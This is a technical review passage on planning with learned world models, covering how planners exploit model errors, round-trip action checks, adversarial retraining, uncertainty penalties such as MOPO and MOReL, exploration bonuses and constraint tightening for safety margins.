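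To remedy this, Boney and colleagues penalised unfamiliar trajectories. They trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove noise added to short stretches of recorded states and actions. This network changes unfamiliar stretches much more than familiar ones, so the planner adds a penalty proportional to ‖g(x) − x‖² for each stretch x, where g(x) is the network's output. In the reactor, the penalised plan reached the production target in about ten hours, faster than the conventional controllers, and the real trajectory stayed close to the predicted one.

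On half-cheetah, the penalty made gradient-based planning work and lowered CEM's average cost from −10,955 to −12,967, though individual results varied by about 3,000. With the penalty in place from the start of training, the system learned to run within a few trials but stopped improving after about ten. This may be partly because a planner that avoids unfamiliar trajectories collects little new data.

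### Executing the plan after every iteration

Most tests of a planner execute only its final plan, so they don't show whether the search found a better one earlier. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) therefore ran CEM on released latent world models for its usual 30 iterations and executed the current plan from the starting state after each iteration.

On the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, CEM's plans with DINO-WM failed on 44% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 61% after 30, and 72% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The change was smaller with LeWorldModel. Failures rose from 32% to 36% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 20% to 23% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

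Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it doesn't when executed. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems that its final plan fails, among those that its plan solved after at least one iteration. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. Some of the 122 may have been solved by luck, since the planner had 30 chances at each problem. But on all 61 problems where the comparison was possible, the model predicted a lower cost for the final, failing plan than for the one that had worked.

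Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from one iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. At iteration 20 only 44% did, and the rest was model error. The two mechanisms combine as the search narrows, with the candidates becoming more alike and the model's errors determining more of the choices between them.

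Seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner tested failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had previously solved. These seven included both CEM and MPPI, and all three world models in the study. The other six failed on at most 8%.

An obvious precaution is to clip every sampled action to the range of the training data, similar to the limit on V-JEPA 2-AC's movements. On Wall, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and the failure rate from 61% to 48%. On TwoRoom, the adversarial rate fell from 7% to 1%, but the failure rate rose from 23% to 30%. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were out of range before clipping, and clipping left the adversarial rate at 16%. Clipping limits each action separately, so a plan can still combine ordinary actions in a sequence that is absent from the training data.

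Novelty scores, which measure how unlike the training data a prediction is, did not help either. Tian and colleagues tested how well such scores separate failing plans from successful ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The planner searches for predictions that resemble the goal image, which is realistic, so when it picks a bad plan, the predicted end state still looks ordinary.

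### Reading the actions back

A plan contains actions as well as predicted states, and the actions should match the predicted movement. If the actions would move the agent 2 metres but the predicted states are only 1 metre apart, something is wrong, even if both states look normal.

In ACID, Seo and colleagues apply this idea by training an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that led from one state to the next. The planner estimates the action between each pair of consecutive predicted states and adds the difference between the estimated and planned actions to the plan's cost. This improved planning with four world models on six tasks, and matched the original planner's accuracy with much less computation. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) chose plans by how consistent their actions and predicted states were, which improved success on two simulated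 robot benchmarks without further training.

The world models that Tian and colleagues studied predict only one state for every five actions. An agent that moves 1 metre in the first step and then waits ends in the same place as one that waits and then moves 1 metre in the fifth. A network given only the states before and after the five actions cannot distinguish these plans. Its best estimate is the average, 0.2 metres per step, so its output does not match either plan, although both are sound.

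Their round-trip check therefore compares only the sum of each block of five actions. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variation in these sums, while a network for the individual actions did no better than always guessing the mean. The planner then minimises

predicted cost + λ × average squared mismatch of the sums

The planner resets λ, the weight on the mismatch penalty, in each iteration so that the penalty's influence doesn't depend on the cost's units. Suppose a good plan has a predicted cost of 0.3 and a mismatch of 0.1, while a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.5. With λ = 1, their totals are 0.4 and 0.6, and the planner chooses the good plan. With λ = 0.4, the totals are 0.34 and 0.30, and it chooses the bad one. The mismatch check only has to steer the planner away from bad plans often enough, even if it can't identify them reliably.

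The table gives failure rates for the final plan without replanning:

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Failures, planner alone | Failures with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 76% | 45% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 61% | 24% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 63% | 59% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 44% | 6% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 38% | 28% |
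| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 36% | 21% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 29% | 25% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | CEM | 8% | 18% | 19% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 23% | 19% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 33% | 48% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 8% | 12% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The check helped all seven planners with a high adversarial rate, and the improvement was statistically significant for five. It added at most 3.1% to planning time in the main CEM tests. On Wall, stopping CEM at its best iteration still left 44% of problems unsolved, and penalizing disagreement between five predictors left 39% unsolved.

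The gains were smaller with replanning. Failures fell from 30% to 19% on Cube, from 15% to 13% on TwoRoom, and from 12% to 11% on Wall. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate, and a second plan can correct the first. A version that compared individual actions, as ACID does, lowered failures on Cube from 30% to 25% but raised them on Wall from 12% to 24%. That version was a reimplementation with a simpler network, so it is weak evidence about ACID.

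The lower rows of the table show that the check can do harm. With JEPA-WM on PushT, failures rose from 33% to 48%. Tian and colleagues advise measuring a planner's adversarial rate on about 50 problems before adding the check, and leaving the check out if the rate is low. That is easy in a simulator, but a real robot would have to execute up to 30 plans for each problem, including the bad ones, and start each plan from the same state.

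The sum of a block of actions is also less informative when the actions do not simply add up. On Reacher, where the actions are torques on two joints, the check lowered failures only from 63% to 59%. The check also tests only whether the prediction agrees with the actions. If a model wrongly predicts that a gripper will keep hold of a cup, the plan will still pass as long as the arm's predicted movement matches its commands.

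### The faulty labels behind the Wall result

Wall had the highest adversarial rates, and Tian and colleagues traced its CEM result to an error in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the recorded images, but only one in the stored positions, which the model also learns to predict. The model therefore predicts position changes half as large as the real ones, and the search exploits this by choosing actions that are too large. The model's loss on held-out data did not reveal the error.

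Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions lowered CEM's failure rate on Wall from 61% to 18% and its adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning with the original positions still left 58% of a 50-problem sample unsolved. With correct labels, this planner would belong with the six that lose few problems. The most dramatic result therefore comes from a fault in one dataset, and it is weak evidence of how often planners exploit a model trained on sound data. The 16% on Cube is better evidence, since the researchers report no such fault there.

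Without any label correction, the round-trip check lowered the failure rate on Wall to 24%, which is not significantly worse than 18%. This is useful because engineers often do not know what is wrong with their data.

### Retraining the model

Another approach is to change the model so the planner finds fewer errors to exploit. Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of doing this for gradient-based planning with DINO-WM.

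In online world modelling, the planner makes a plan with the current model, and a simulator executes it. The resulting trajectory shows what the planned actions do, so the researchers add it to the training data, retrain the model and repeat the process. This supplies data from the regions that the planner's search reaches, but it requires a simulator.

Adversarial world modelling uses only the existing recordings. For each recorded transition, the training algorithm calculates which small change to the latent state and the action would most increase the prediction error. It makes that change and trains the model to still predict the original next state. The model's predictions then vary less sharply with the actions, so the planner's gradients are less likely to lead it to actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

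With 50 trials per task and replanning after every action, the failure rates were as follows:

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online training | Gradient, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 24% | 24% | 8% | 8% |
| PointMaze | 32% | 12% | 2% | 8% |
| Wall | 20% | 20% | 4% | 18% |
| Reacher | 58% | not tested | 24% | 34% |

Online training helped only on PointMaze, where a ball must roll through a maze. Agrawal and colleagues had expected it to help more, and conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause. They plotted the cost over a range of actions for PushT and found that adversarial training had removed many local minima, while online training had hardly changed the surface. Their conclusion fits Liu and colleagues' equation, in which the planner responds to the slope of the error rather than its size. But Agrawal and colleagues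 fine-tuned for only one pass over the new trajectories, so more rounds might still help.

Adversarial training requires choosing how much to change the latent state. Changes that are too large alter what the state means and make planning worse. The more recent *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to compare the recorded action with alternatives. This reduced the real planning error of LeWorldModel and one other latent model.

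Unlike the round-trip check, retraining changes the world model's predictions and adds no planning time. The check leaves the world model unchanged and needs only a small extra network, which took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube. The published results do not show which works better, because Agrawal and colleagues retrained for gradient-based planning, while Tian and colleagues tested the check with CEM and MPPI.

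### Failures with other causes

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. To distinguish this from model error, Jia and colleagues used tasks with known solutions. If the model assigns the known solution a lower cost than every plan CEM tried, the search caused the failure. If the model assigns a lower cost to one of CEM's failing plans, the model caused it.

On PushT, the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and in 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the model never gave the known solution the better score. The cost function was sound there. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the real final image, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94. When they applied it to the predicted image, it scored 0.54, close to chance. On new Metaworld tasks, a planner that used the model to choose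 among recorded demonstrations failed at least 48% of the time. Executing the average of the 30 most similar demonstrations, without using the model, failed 24% of the time.

The size of the model's errors seems to determine which cause of failure is most common. When Jia and colleagues changed only the numerical precision of the PushT models, by reducing it, model errors came to cause most failures.

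For Wall, they attribute 19 of 25 failures to the search. This finding and that of Tian and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The model may score a bad plan above the adequate one that CEM found earlier, and score a perfect solution that CEM never sampled higher still.

Some researchers have described CEM as comparatively robust to model error. Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between the predicted and real cost of its plans on PointMaze, while gradient-based planning had a large gap. Tian and colleagues likewise found an adversarial rate of zero for CEM on that task. CEM may be more robust because it averages its elites, so an error that favours only a narrow range of actions has little effect on the plan. The results on Wall, Cube and Reacher show that this robustness has limits.

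Replanning can also help. On Wall, CEM's first plan failed on 46% of problems, but after a second plan only 12% remained unsolved. Boney and colleagues warn that replanning with warm starts can have the opposite effect, because the planner in effect optimises every action for many more iterations and has more opportunity to exploit the model. Replanning also comes too late for some mistakes. For example, a reactor that has exceeded its pressure limit may already have shut down.

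## Adding an uncertainty penalty to the planner's objective

Clipping the actions, checking them against the predicted states and retraining the model are all ways to keep a planner away from plans that the model gets wrong. Another approach lets the planner consider such plans but raises their cost where the model is uncertain. The planner then minimises

predicted cost + λ × uncertainty

The predicted cost is usually an average over an ensemble, and the weight λ sets how much each unit of uncertainty adds to the objective. With λ = 0, the planner uses only the average cost, as PETS does.

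### Two routes and four models

Suppose a car can take route A or route B, and four models predict the cost of each:

| Route | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 0.71 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 23 | 8 | 8.69 |

The cost of 23 represents a crash. B's mean cost is 2 lower than A's, so a planner that minimizes only mean cost picks B. But the standard deviation of B's costs is 7.98 higher. If the planner minimizes the mean plus λ standard deviations, it switches to A once λ exceeds 2/7.98, or about 0.25.

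The planner could add the variance instead of the standard deviation, but then the right λ depends on the units of cost. B's variance is higher by 75, so the planner switches plans at a λ of about 0.027. If the engineer doubles every cost, that λ falls to 0.013, while the λ for the standard deviation stays at 0.25.

Both measures penalise unusually low predicted costs as well as unusually high ones. For example, if the models predict costs of 10, 10, 9 and 1 for a route C, the standard deviation is 3.77. With λ = 1, C scores 11.3 against A's 10.7, so the planner picks A even though no model predicts a higher cost for C than for A.

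Three other objectives avoid this mistake, because lowering one of the predicted costs never makes a plan's score worse.

The simplest method scores each plan by the highest cost that any model in the ensemble predicts for it. A single bad model can then determine which plan is chosen, and adding models to the ensemble can only raise a plan's score or leave it unchanged.

Conditional value at risk averages the worst outcomes, such as the worst half. With four models, averaging the worst quarter means using only the worst model's outcome.

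Exponential weighting replaces each predicted cost J with exp(θJ), averages the results, takes the logarithm and divides by θ. For small θ, this is close to the mean cost plus θ/2 times the variance. For large θ, it approaches the highest cost predicted by any ensemble member. These weights emphasise the high-cost outcomes of a single plan, unlike MPPI's exponential weights, which favour low-cost plans.

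| Objective | A | B | Choice | A with 10 added | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 8 | B | 20 | B |
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 10.7 | 16.7 | A | 20.7 | B |
| Average of the worst half | 10.5 | 13.5 | A | 20.5 | B |
| Exponential weighting, θ = 0.1 | 10.0 | 12.6 | A | 20.0 | B |
| Exponential weighting, θ = 1 | 10.2 | 21.6 | A | 20.2 | A |
| Worst member | 11 | 23 | A | 21 | A |

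All of these objectives are computed from the total cost of the plan under each model. Many systems instead measure the uncertainty of the predicted state at every step and add it up along the plan. They can measure it by ensemble disagreement, which mainly reflects missing data, or by the variance each network predicts, which reflects noise.

The drawback of measuring state uncertainty is that some of it has no effect on the cost. If wind rocks the car on route A without slowing it down, the measure might be 9 for A. With λ = 1, A would then score 19, and the planner would choose B even if B's measure stayed at 8.7.

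### A price on risk or a limit on risk

Now suppose roadworks add 10 to every predicted cost of A. With λ = 1, A scores 20.7 and B still scores 16.7, so the planner picks B. One model in four still predicts a crash for B, and the choice changed only because A's predicted costs rose.

A limit of one crash in ten excludes B with or without the roadworks, because a quarter of the models predict a crash on B. A penalty only weighs risk against the rest of the objective, so the planner may still choose a risky route if the alternative is bad enough. The worst-member objective and the stronger exponential weighting penalize risk heavily enough to choose A after the roadworks, but both would choose B if the roadworks added 13 instead of 10.

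Like any hard constraint, the limit can leave the planner without an admissible plan, as it would here if A were closed. An ensemble of four also gives a coarse estimate of the crash probability, since the share of models that predict a crash can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023), Kim, Mun and colleagues saw the same difference in a simulated off-road vehicle. They used a variant of MPPI with an ensemble of five networks to plan 3.5 seconds ahead on terrain with large bumps and rough patches. They measured uncertainty as the variance among sampled predictions.

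Without a penalty, the vehicle drove over the bumps and eventually overturned. With a penalty proportional to the uncertainty, it drove around high bumps in two places but still went over the largest one. Kim and colleagues then added a second penalty, as large as the one for leaving the track, wherever the uncertainty exceeded a threshold. With this penalty, the vehicle slowed down before the largest bump and took a detour. Its highest roll acceleration was 18 rad/s², compared with 34 under the proportional penalty and 31 with none. The second penalty is still a term in the objective rather than a hard constraint, but it is so large that saving time can hardly outweigh it.

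### Why a large enough penalty bounds the true cost

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try out actions. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proved that an uncertainty penalty can give a guarantee in this setting. MOPO trains a policy inside a learned model, but the argument applies equally to a planner that compares action sequences. The paper uses rewards, while the version below uses costs.

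Let J be the expected total cost of a policy in the real system and Ĵ its expected total cost in the model. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, weights each step slightly less than the one before. Let V(x) be the future cost in the real system from state x under the same policy.

1. Imagine running the policy in the model for j steps and in the real system from then on. With j = 0 the cost is J, and as j grows it approaches Ĵ.
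2. Increasing j by one changes a single transition, which now comes from the model instead of the real system. Let G(x, u) be the average of V at the model's next state minus its average at the real next state. The change in cost is then γʲ⁺¹ times the average of G at step j.
3. Adding up all these changes gives the whole difference between Ĵ and J. Therefore

   J = average over model rollouts of Σ γᵏ [ℓ(x(k), u(k)) − γG(x(k), u(k))]

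4. Nobody can calculate G, because V depends on the real system. But suppose V changes by at most c for each unit of distance between two states. For deterministic dynamics, |G| is then at most c times the distance between the predicted and the real next state.
5. Suppose a measure U(x, u) is at least as large as this distance at every state and action. With λ = γc,

   J ≤ average over model rollouts of Σ γᵏ [ℓ(x(k), u(k)) + λU(x(k), u(k))]

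The right-hand side is the penalised model cost, so a policy with a low penalised cost performs at least that well in reality. The inequality holds for all policies at once, so searching through many of them doesn't weaken it, as it would weaken a safety margin that is valid only for a typical plan.

The same steps also limit how much the penalty can worsen the chosen policy. For any policy, Ĵ exceeds J by at most λ times the policy's total uncertainty, and the penalty adds another λ times that total. The true cost of the policy with the lowest penalised cost therefore exceeds that of any other policy by at most 2λ times the other policy's total uncertainty. The policy that collected the data mostly visits states where the model is accurate, so its total should be small. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO's policy should do at least about as well as the data-collecting policy.

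They consider the assumption about V in step 4 generally impossible to verify. Their preferred version assumes only that the cost of each step is bounded, and it measures the model's error by the difference between the predicted and real probabilities of the next state. This assumption is much weaker, but it makes the penalty very large. If costs lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V can be anything from −100 to 100, and λ is 99. If the model then puts only 0.5% of the probability in the wrong place, the penalty adds 0.99 to the cost of the step, which is at most 1 without the penalty.

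### What MOPO penalises in practice

The guarantee depends on U being at least as large as the model's error, and measuring that error everywhere would require knowing the real dynamics. MOPO therefore uses an estimate, the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

MOPO's uncertainty measure ignores disagreement between the networks. In the earlier cart example, three networks predict movements of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres, each with a variance of 0.04. MOPO's measure is 0.2 metres, the standard deviation of each prediction, and it would be the same if all three networks predicted exactly 1 metre. The standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which includes disagreement, is 0.26 metres. If the cart actually moves 0.5 metres, the average prediction is wrong by 0.5 metres, which is more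 than either measure.

Raising λ can compensate for an uncertainty measure that is too small by a constant factor. If model 4 is right about route B, the true cost is 23, but the mean plus one standard deviation is only 16.7. λ has to be at least 1.73 for the objective to include the full cost of the crash.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. They used four datasets for each of three robots (half-cheetah, the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker2d). The recordings came from random, partly trained or expert policies, or from a mixture. D4RL scores a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. Subtracting a score from 100 gives the shortfall, so lower is better and a negative value means the policy beat the expert.

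MOPO's average shortfall over the twelve datasets was 63, compared with 76 for MBPO, a nearly identical method without the penalty. The penalty reduced the shortfall on 11 of the 12 datasets but raised it from 44 to 76 on the hopper dataset that included expert recordings in its mixture. Simply imitating the recordings in that dataset gave a shortfall of −12. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise reports that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the recordings include it.

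A penalty doesn't necessarily limit the policy to behaviour in the data. In another test, the recordings showed the half-cheetah running, but the new cost function rewarded jumping. The best recorded trajectory had a cost of −1,809 under the new function. The policy trained without a penalty averaged −2,971, while MOPO averaged −4,017 and varied far less between training runs. Imitating the recordings could not have produced these results, because no recording showed jumping.

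### Stopping at the edge of the known region

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), developed at the same time, uses a different rule. It classifies each combination of state and action as known if the largest distance between any two models' predictions is below a threshold, and as unknown otherwise. For the cart, this distance is 0.4 metres.

In MOReL, a rollout that takes an unknown action moves to an artificial state called HALT and stays there, with a large penalty for every remaining step. Suppose a ten-step plan crosses one uncertain stretch at step 3 and then returns to familiar states. MOPO penalizes that stretch and counts the rest of the plan as usual. MOReL ends the plan there and loses any reward the policy could have earned afterwards. Yu and colleagues see this as a potential advantage of MOPO's softer penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky steps and return.

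HALT limits uncertainty only if its cost is high enough. The policy will still cross an unknown stretch late in the plan if doing so saves more than the HALT cost of the remaining steps. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends uncertain rollouts in a state with zero further reward, without MOReL's extra penalty. This discourages uncertainty when each further step earns a reward, but if every step had a positive cost, it would make uncertain states attractive because entering one would stop the cost from accumulating.

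Kidambi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the rule can reduce the reward. The limit depends on the average of γᵀ, where T is the step at which the best possible policy first enters an unknown region. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is 0.37 if T is 100 and 0.007 if T is 500. So MOReL can come close to the best policy if that policy stays in the known region for a long time. They show that no other method that learns only from the recordings can do much better in the worst case.

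Without the rule, their policies improved at first, but on three of the four simulated robots they often got worse after a few hundred updates, which suggests that they were exploiting the model. The rule made learning much more stable, and the true cost was never much higher than the cost in the pessimistic model. But the results still depended on the quality of the data. The hopper reached a cost of −3,642 with recordings from a partly trained policy, but only −2,354 with the same amount of data from a random policy.

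MOReL's average shortfall on D4RL was 36 and MOPO's was 63, but the comparison isn't fair because MOReL was tested on a later version of the benchmark with better recordings. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL's model as similar to MOPO's with early termination added, and provides a framework in which researchers can combine the termination with the uncertainty penalty.

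### Which measure tracks the error best

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six uncertainty measures with the real prediction error, which they could calculate because the systems were simulated. In one of two tests, they trained a model on one dataset and evaluated it on recordings of the same robot under other policies.

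The second test examined model exploitation directly. They trained policies in the model without a penalty and selected the five whose performance the model overestimated most. They then replayed the predicted trajectories in the simulator, one transition at a time, and measured the error in each prediction.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the squared error, where 1 means that the measure puts all predictions in the right order and 0 means that it is uninformative:

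| Measure | Half-cheetah, other recordings | Half-cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest distance between two predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
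| Variance of the models' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first four measures perform similarly, and the plain standard deviation is slightly better than the ones MOPO and MOReL use. MOPO's measure does surprisingly well, given that it ignores disagreement. On half-cheetah, all four are clearly less reliable on the exploited model than on ordinary recordings, but there is no such drop on hopper. Testing a measure on held-out recordings can therefore overstate how well it will work once a planner has searched for low-cost trajectories.

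Lu and colleagues also tested whether the measures detect unfamiliar states or wrong predictions. The ensemble's standard deviation scored 0.90 at identifying the worst 10% of predictions and 0.79 at identifying the 10% farthest from the training data, where 0.5 is again chance. The difference is useful for planning, because a model can be right about states that are far from its data. The denoising penalty that Boney and colleagues used for the chemical reactor responds to unfamiliarity, so it may also penalize unfamiliar plans that the model predicts correctly.

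In these rollouts, the errors often came in brief spikes, and the predictions could then return to valid states. Errors don't have to grow steadily, although the worst-case bound for compounding errors allows it. Lu and colleagues found that rollouts could be much longer than the five steps or fewer used in MOPO if the penalty was large enough to account for the spikes.

### Ending a rollout when too little information is left

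Later work uses stopping rules to make long rollouts reliable. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) describe Infoprop in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, a position paper about their own group's methods. Infoprop separates disagreement from noise before it continues a rollout.

In the cart example, noise alone gives a standard deviation of 0.63 metres after ten commands, but switching networks at every step of a rollout raises it to 0.82. A policy trained on such rollouts would learn to handle randomness that the real cart doesn't have. Infoprop combines the three predictions into one with a mean of 1 metre and a variance of 0.04, so the simulated cart has only as much randomness as the networks predict for the real one.

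Infoprop uses the disagreement to determine when a rollout ends. It stops the rollout if the uncertainty at a single step exceeds one threshold, or if the information lost over all steps so far exceeds another. A rollout can therefore end because it reaches unfamiliar states or because many small errors have accumulated.

The group used Infoprop to train a policy for racing the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without constant control. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy substantially outperformed a controller that used nonlinear MPC. Keeping the driving time this short took a great deal of computation, with a high-performance cluster running the simulated rollouts in parallel. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rules, because the two controllers differ in many other ways.

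Frauenknecht and colleagues also apply the idea to safety filters in Dyna-SAuR, which trains a filter that treats leaving the region where model uncertainty is low as a failure, like a crash. During learning, it had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit the expected number of failures. As more data arrive, the low-uncertainty region grows and the filter intervenes less. Dyna-SAuR has no formal guarantee, because it learns the filter from sampled rollouts.

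### Seeking uncertainty in order to learn

A system that still has to improve its model can reverse the sign and minimise

predicted cost − λ × uncertainty

With λ = 1, route A now scores 9.3 and B scores −0.7, so the planner chooses B, and the drive provides evidence about which model is right. Suppose the four models are equally likely to be right and one drive is enough to tell. In three cases out of four, the car can use B from then on at an average cost of 3. In the fourth, the car crashes, and the calculation assumes that it survives and returns to A at a cost of about 10. Later drives then cost 4.75 on average, compared with 10 if the car always takes A.

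Chua and colleagues warned that a bonus for noise can mislead exploration, and Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated car that collected its own training data on a large flat surface. Their planner's objective included a bonus for disagreement between the networks, calculated as the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. An alternative planner used a bonus for total variance, which includes noise. They then tested the two resulting models on a race track.

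Driving kept improving as data accumulated with the disagreement bonus, but with the total-variance bonus it improved at first and got worse after 100 rounds of data collection. Kim and colleagues think the noise kept drawing the car back to ordinary driving, so the data contained too little of the high-speed sliding that the track required. They also tried the disagreement bonus with a horizon of one step, and the resulting model never completed a lap. The car has to build up speed before it can slide, and the benefit of doing so comes after a one-step horizon ends.

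In the finished controller, Kim and colleagues penalized both kinds of uncertainty. An unpredictable movement can be dangerous even if more data would not make it predictable.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, use the penalty and the bonus within the same training process. A policy learns mainly from rollouts in the model, while a planner selects the actions as follows:

1. The policy proposes several actions for the present state.
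2. The planner rolls out each one for a few steps, with the policy choosing the later actions, and adds up the predicted costs and the disagreement between the models.
3. If the action is for a model rollout, the planner adds a multiple of the disagreement to the cost. This keeps the policy's training data in regions where the model is reliable.
4. If the action is for the real system, the planner subtracts a multiple of the disagreement instead. This collects data where the model is uncertain but the predicted cost is low.

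The cost term in step 4 makes exploration more selective. A simulated robot can fall over in many ways, and a planner that chooses actions only for their uncertainty might try many of them, even though modeling falls accurately does little to help the robot walk. Because COPlanner looks several steps ahead, it can also avoid a predictable action that leads into an uncertain region.

Adding COPlanner to existing methods nearly doubled their data efficiency. Average performance rose by 17% and 33% on two sets of tasks with measured states, and by 10% on tasks with camera images. These tasks were simulated, so failures had no consequences. The bonus leads a real robot to the states where a safety check based on the same model is least reliable. Even in their simulation, Kim and colleagues assumed that human supervisors would stop the car before it left the area or got into danger.

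### Choosing the weight

MOPO's theory gives a formula for λ, but only for an uncertainty measure that is never smaller than the real error. In practice, engineers choose λ by trial and error. Yu and colleagues tried values of 1 and 5. Lu and colleagues searched automatically over λ, the measure, the number of models and the rollout length, and the best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39 across the twelve D4RL datasets. The measures have different units, which explains part of this range, but the best λ also varied widely between tasks that used the same measure.

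The search reduced the average shortfall from 66 to 35. On the hopper with expert recordings, the shortfall fell from 75 to −6 with the same measure that MOPO uses, a λ of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. The earlier failure there was probably due to a penalty that was too weak, although the search also changed the rollout length and the number of models.

Such a search is hard to do on a real robot because evaluating each setting takes trial runs with a policy that may be unsafe. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that adjusts λ automatically during training to keep the penalty near a fixed target. With one target and a rollout length of 20 steps for all tasks, the average shortfall was 51. In effect, this rule replaces a fixed λ with a limit on average uncertainty rather than on crashes.

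MOPO and MOReL both use the maximum over the ensemble, which tends to rise as models are added, so the same λ becomes a stronger penalty. The ensemble's standard deviation changes much less, which makes λ easier to tune.

A weight that is too large makes the planner choose predictable outcomes over better ones. Suppose a car is approaching a wall, and its training data contain very little full braking. Four models all predict that full braking will stop the car in time, but their predictions of how far it will skid differ, giving costs of 2, 4, 8 and 10. All four predict that gentle braking will end in a slow collision at a cost of 11. With λ = 2, full braking scores 12.3 and gentle braking 11, so the planner chooses the collision, even though every model predicts a lower cost for full braking. Emergency manoeuvres are rare in most recordings, so a penalty on uncertainty can discourage them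 in emergencies.

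## Tightening safety constraints to allow for model error

With an uncertainty penalty, a planner may choose a slow collision over full braking just because its models predict different skid distances. A planner can avoid this mistake by leaving the objective unchanged and using uncertainty only to decide which plans to allow. It does this by applying a stricter constraint than the real one, a technique called constraint tightening. Full braking is allowed as long as even a long skid would end before the wall. Uncertainty then affects the plan only if it could bring the car near a constraint, whereas a penalty discourages uncertain plans even in an empty car park.

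### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a car must stay short of a wall at position d. The model predicts a Gaussian distribution for the car's position at some future step, with mean m and standard deviation s. A chance constraint requires the car to be short of the wall at that step with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted failure probability.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below z. The car passes the wall with probability 1 − Φ((d − m)/s), which is at most α exactly when

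m ≤ d − z·s, where Φ(z) = 1 − α

The planner can therefore still use the mean prediction, as long as it treats the wall as z standard deviations closer than it is. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645, so a standard deviation of 0.3 metres requires a margin of 0.49 metres.

With several state variables, a flat constraint has the form aᵀx ≤ b, where a is a vector. If the predicted state has mean μ and covariance V, the tightened constraint is

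aᵀμ + z√(aᵀVa) ≤ b

The square root is the standard deviation in the direction of the constraint. If a car's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres along the road and 0.1 metres across it, the car has to stay 0.82 metres from an obstacle ahead but only 0.16 metres from the kerb.

These margins apply to a single step. By the union bound, a 20-step plan has a total failure probability of at most 5% if each step has a failure probability of at most 0.25%. This per-step limit raises z to 2.81 and the margin to 0.84 metres. If the errors at different steps are independent, the exact calculation gives almost the same margin. But if the car has the same error at every step, 0.49 metres is enough for the whole plan. The errors of learned models often persist from step to step, so the union bound tends to give a larger margin than necessary.

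Extending the guarantee to an hour of driving at ten steps a second, or 36,000 steps, raises the margin only to 1.41 metres. But this assumes the Gaussian is accurate for events with a probability of about one in 700,000, which few datasets could confirm.

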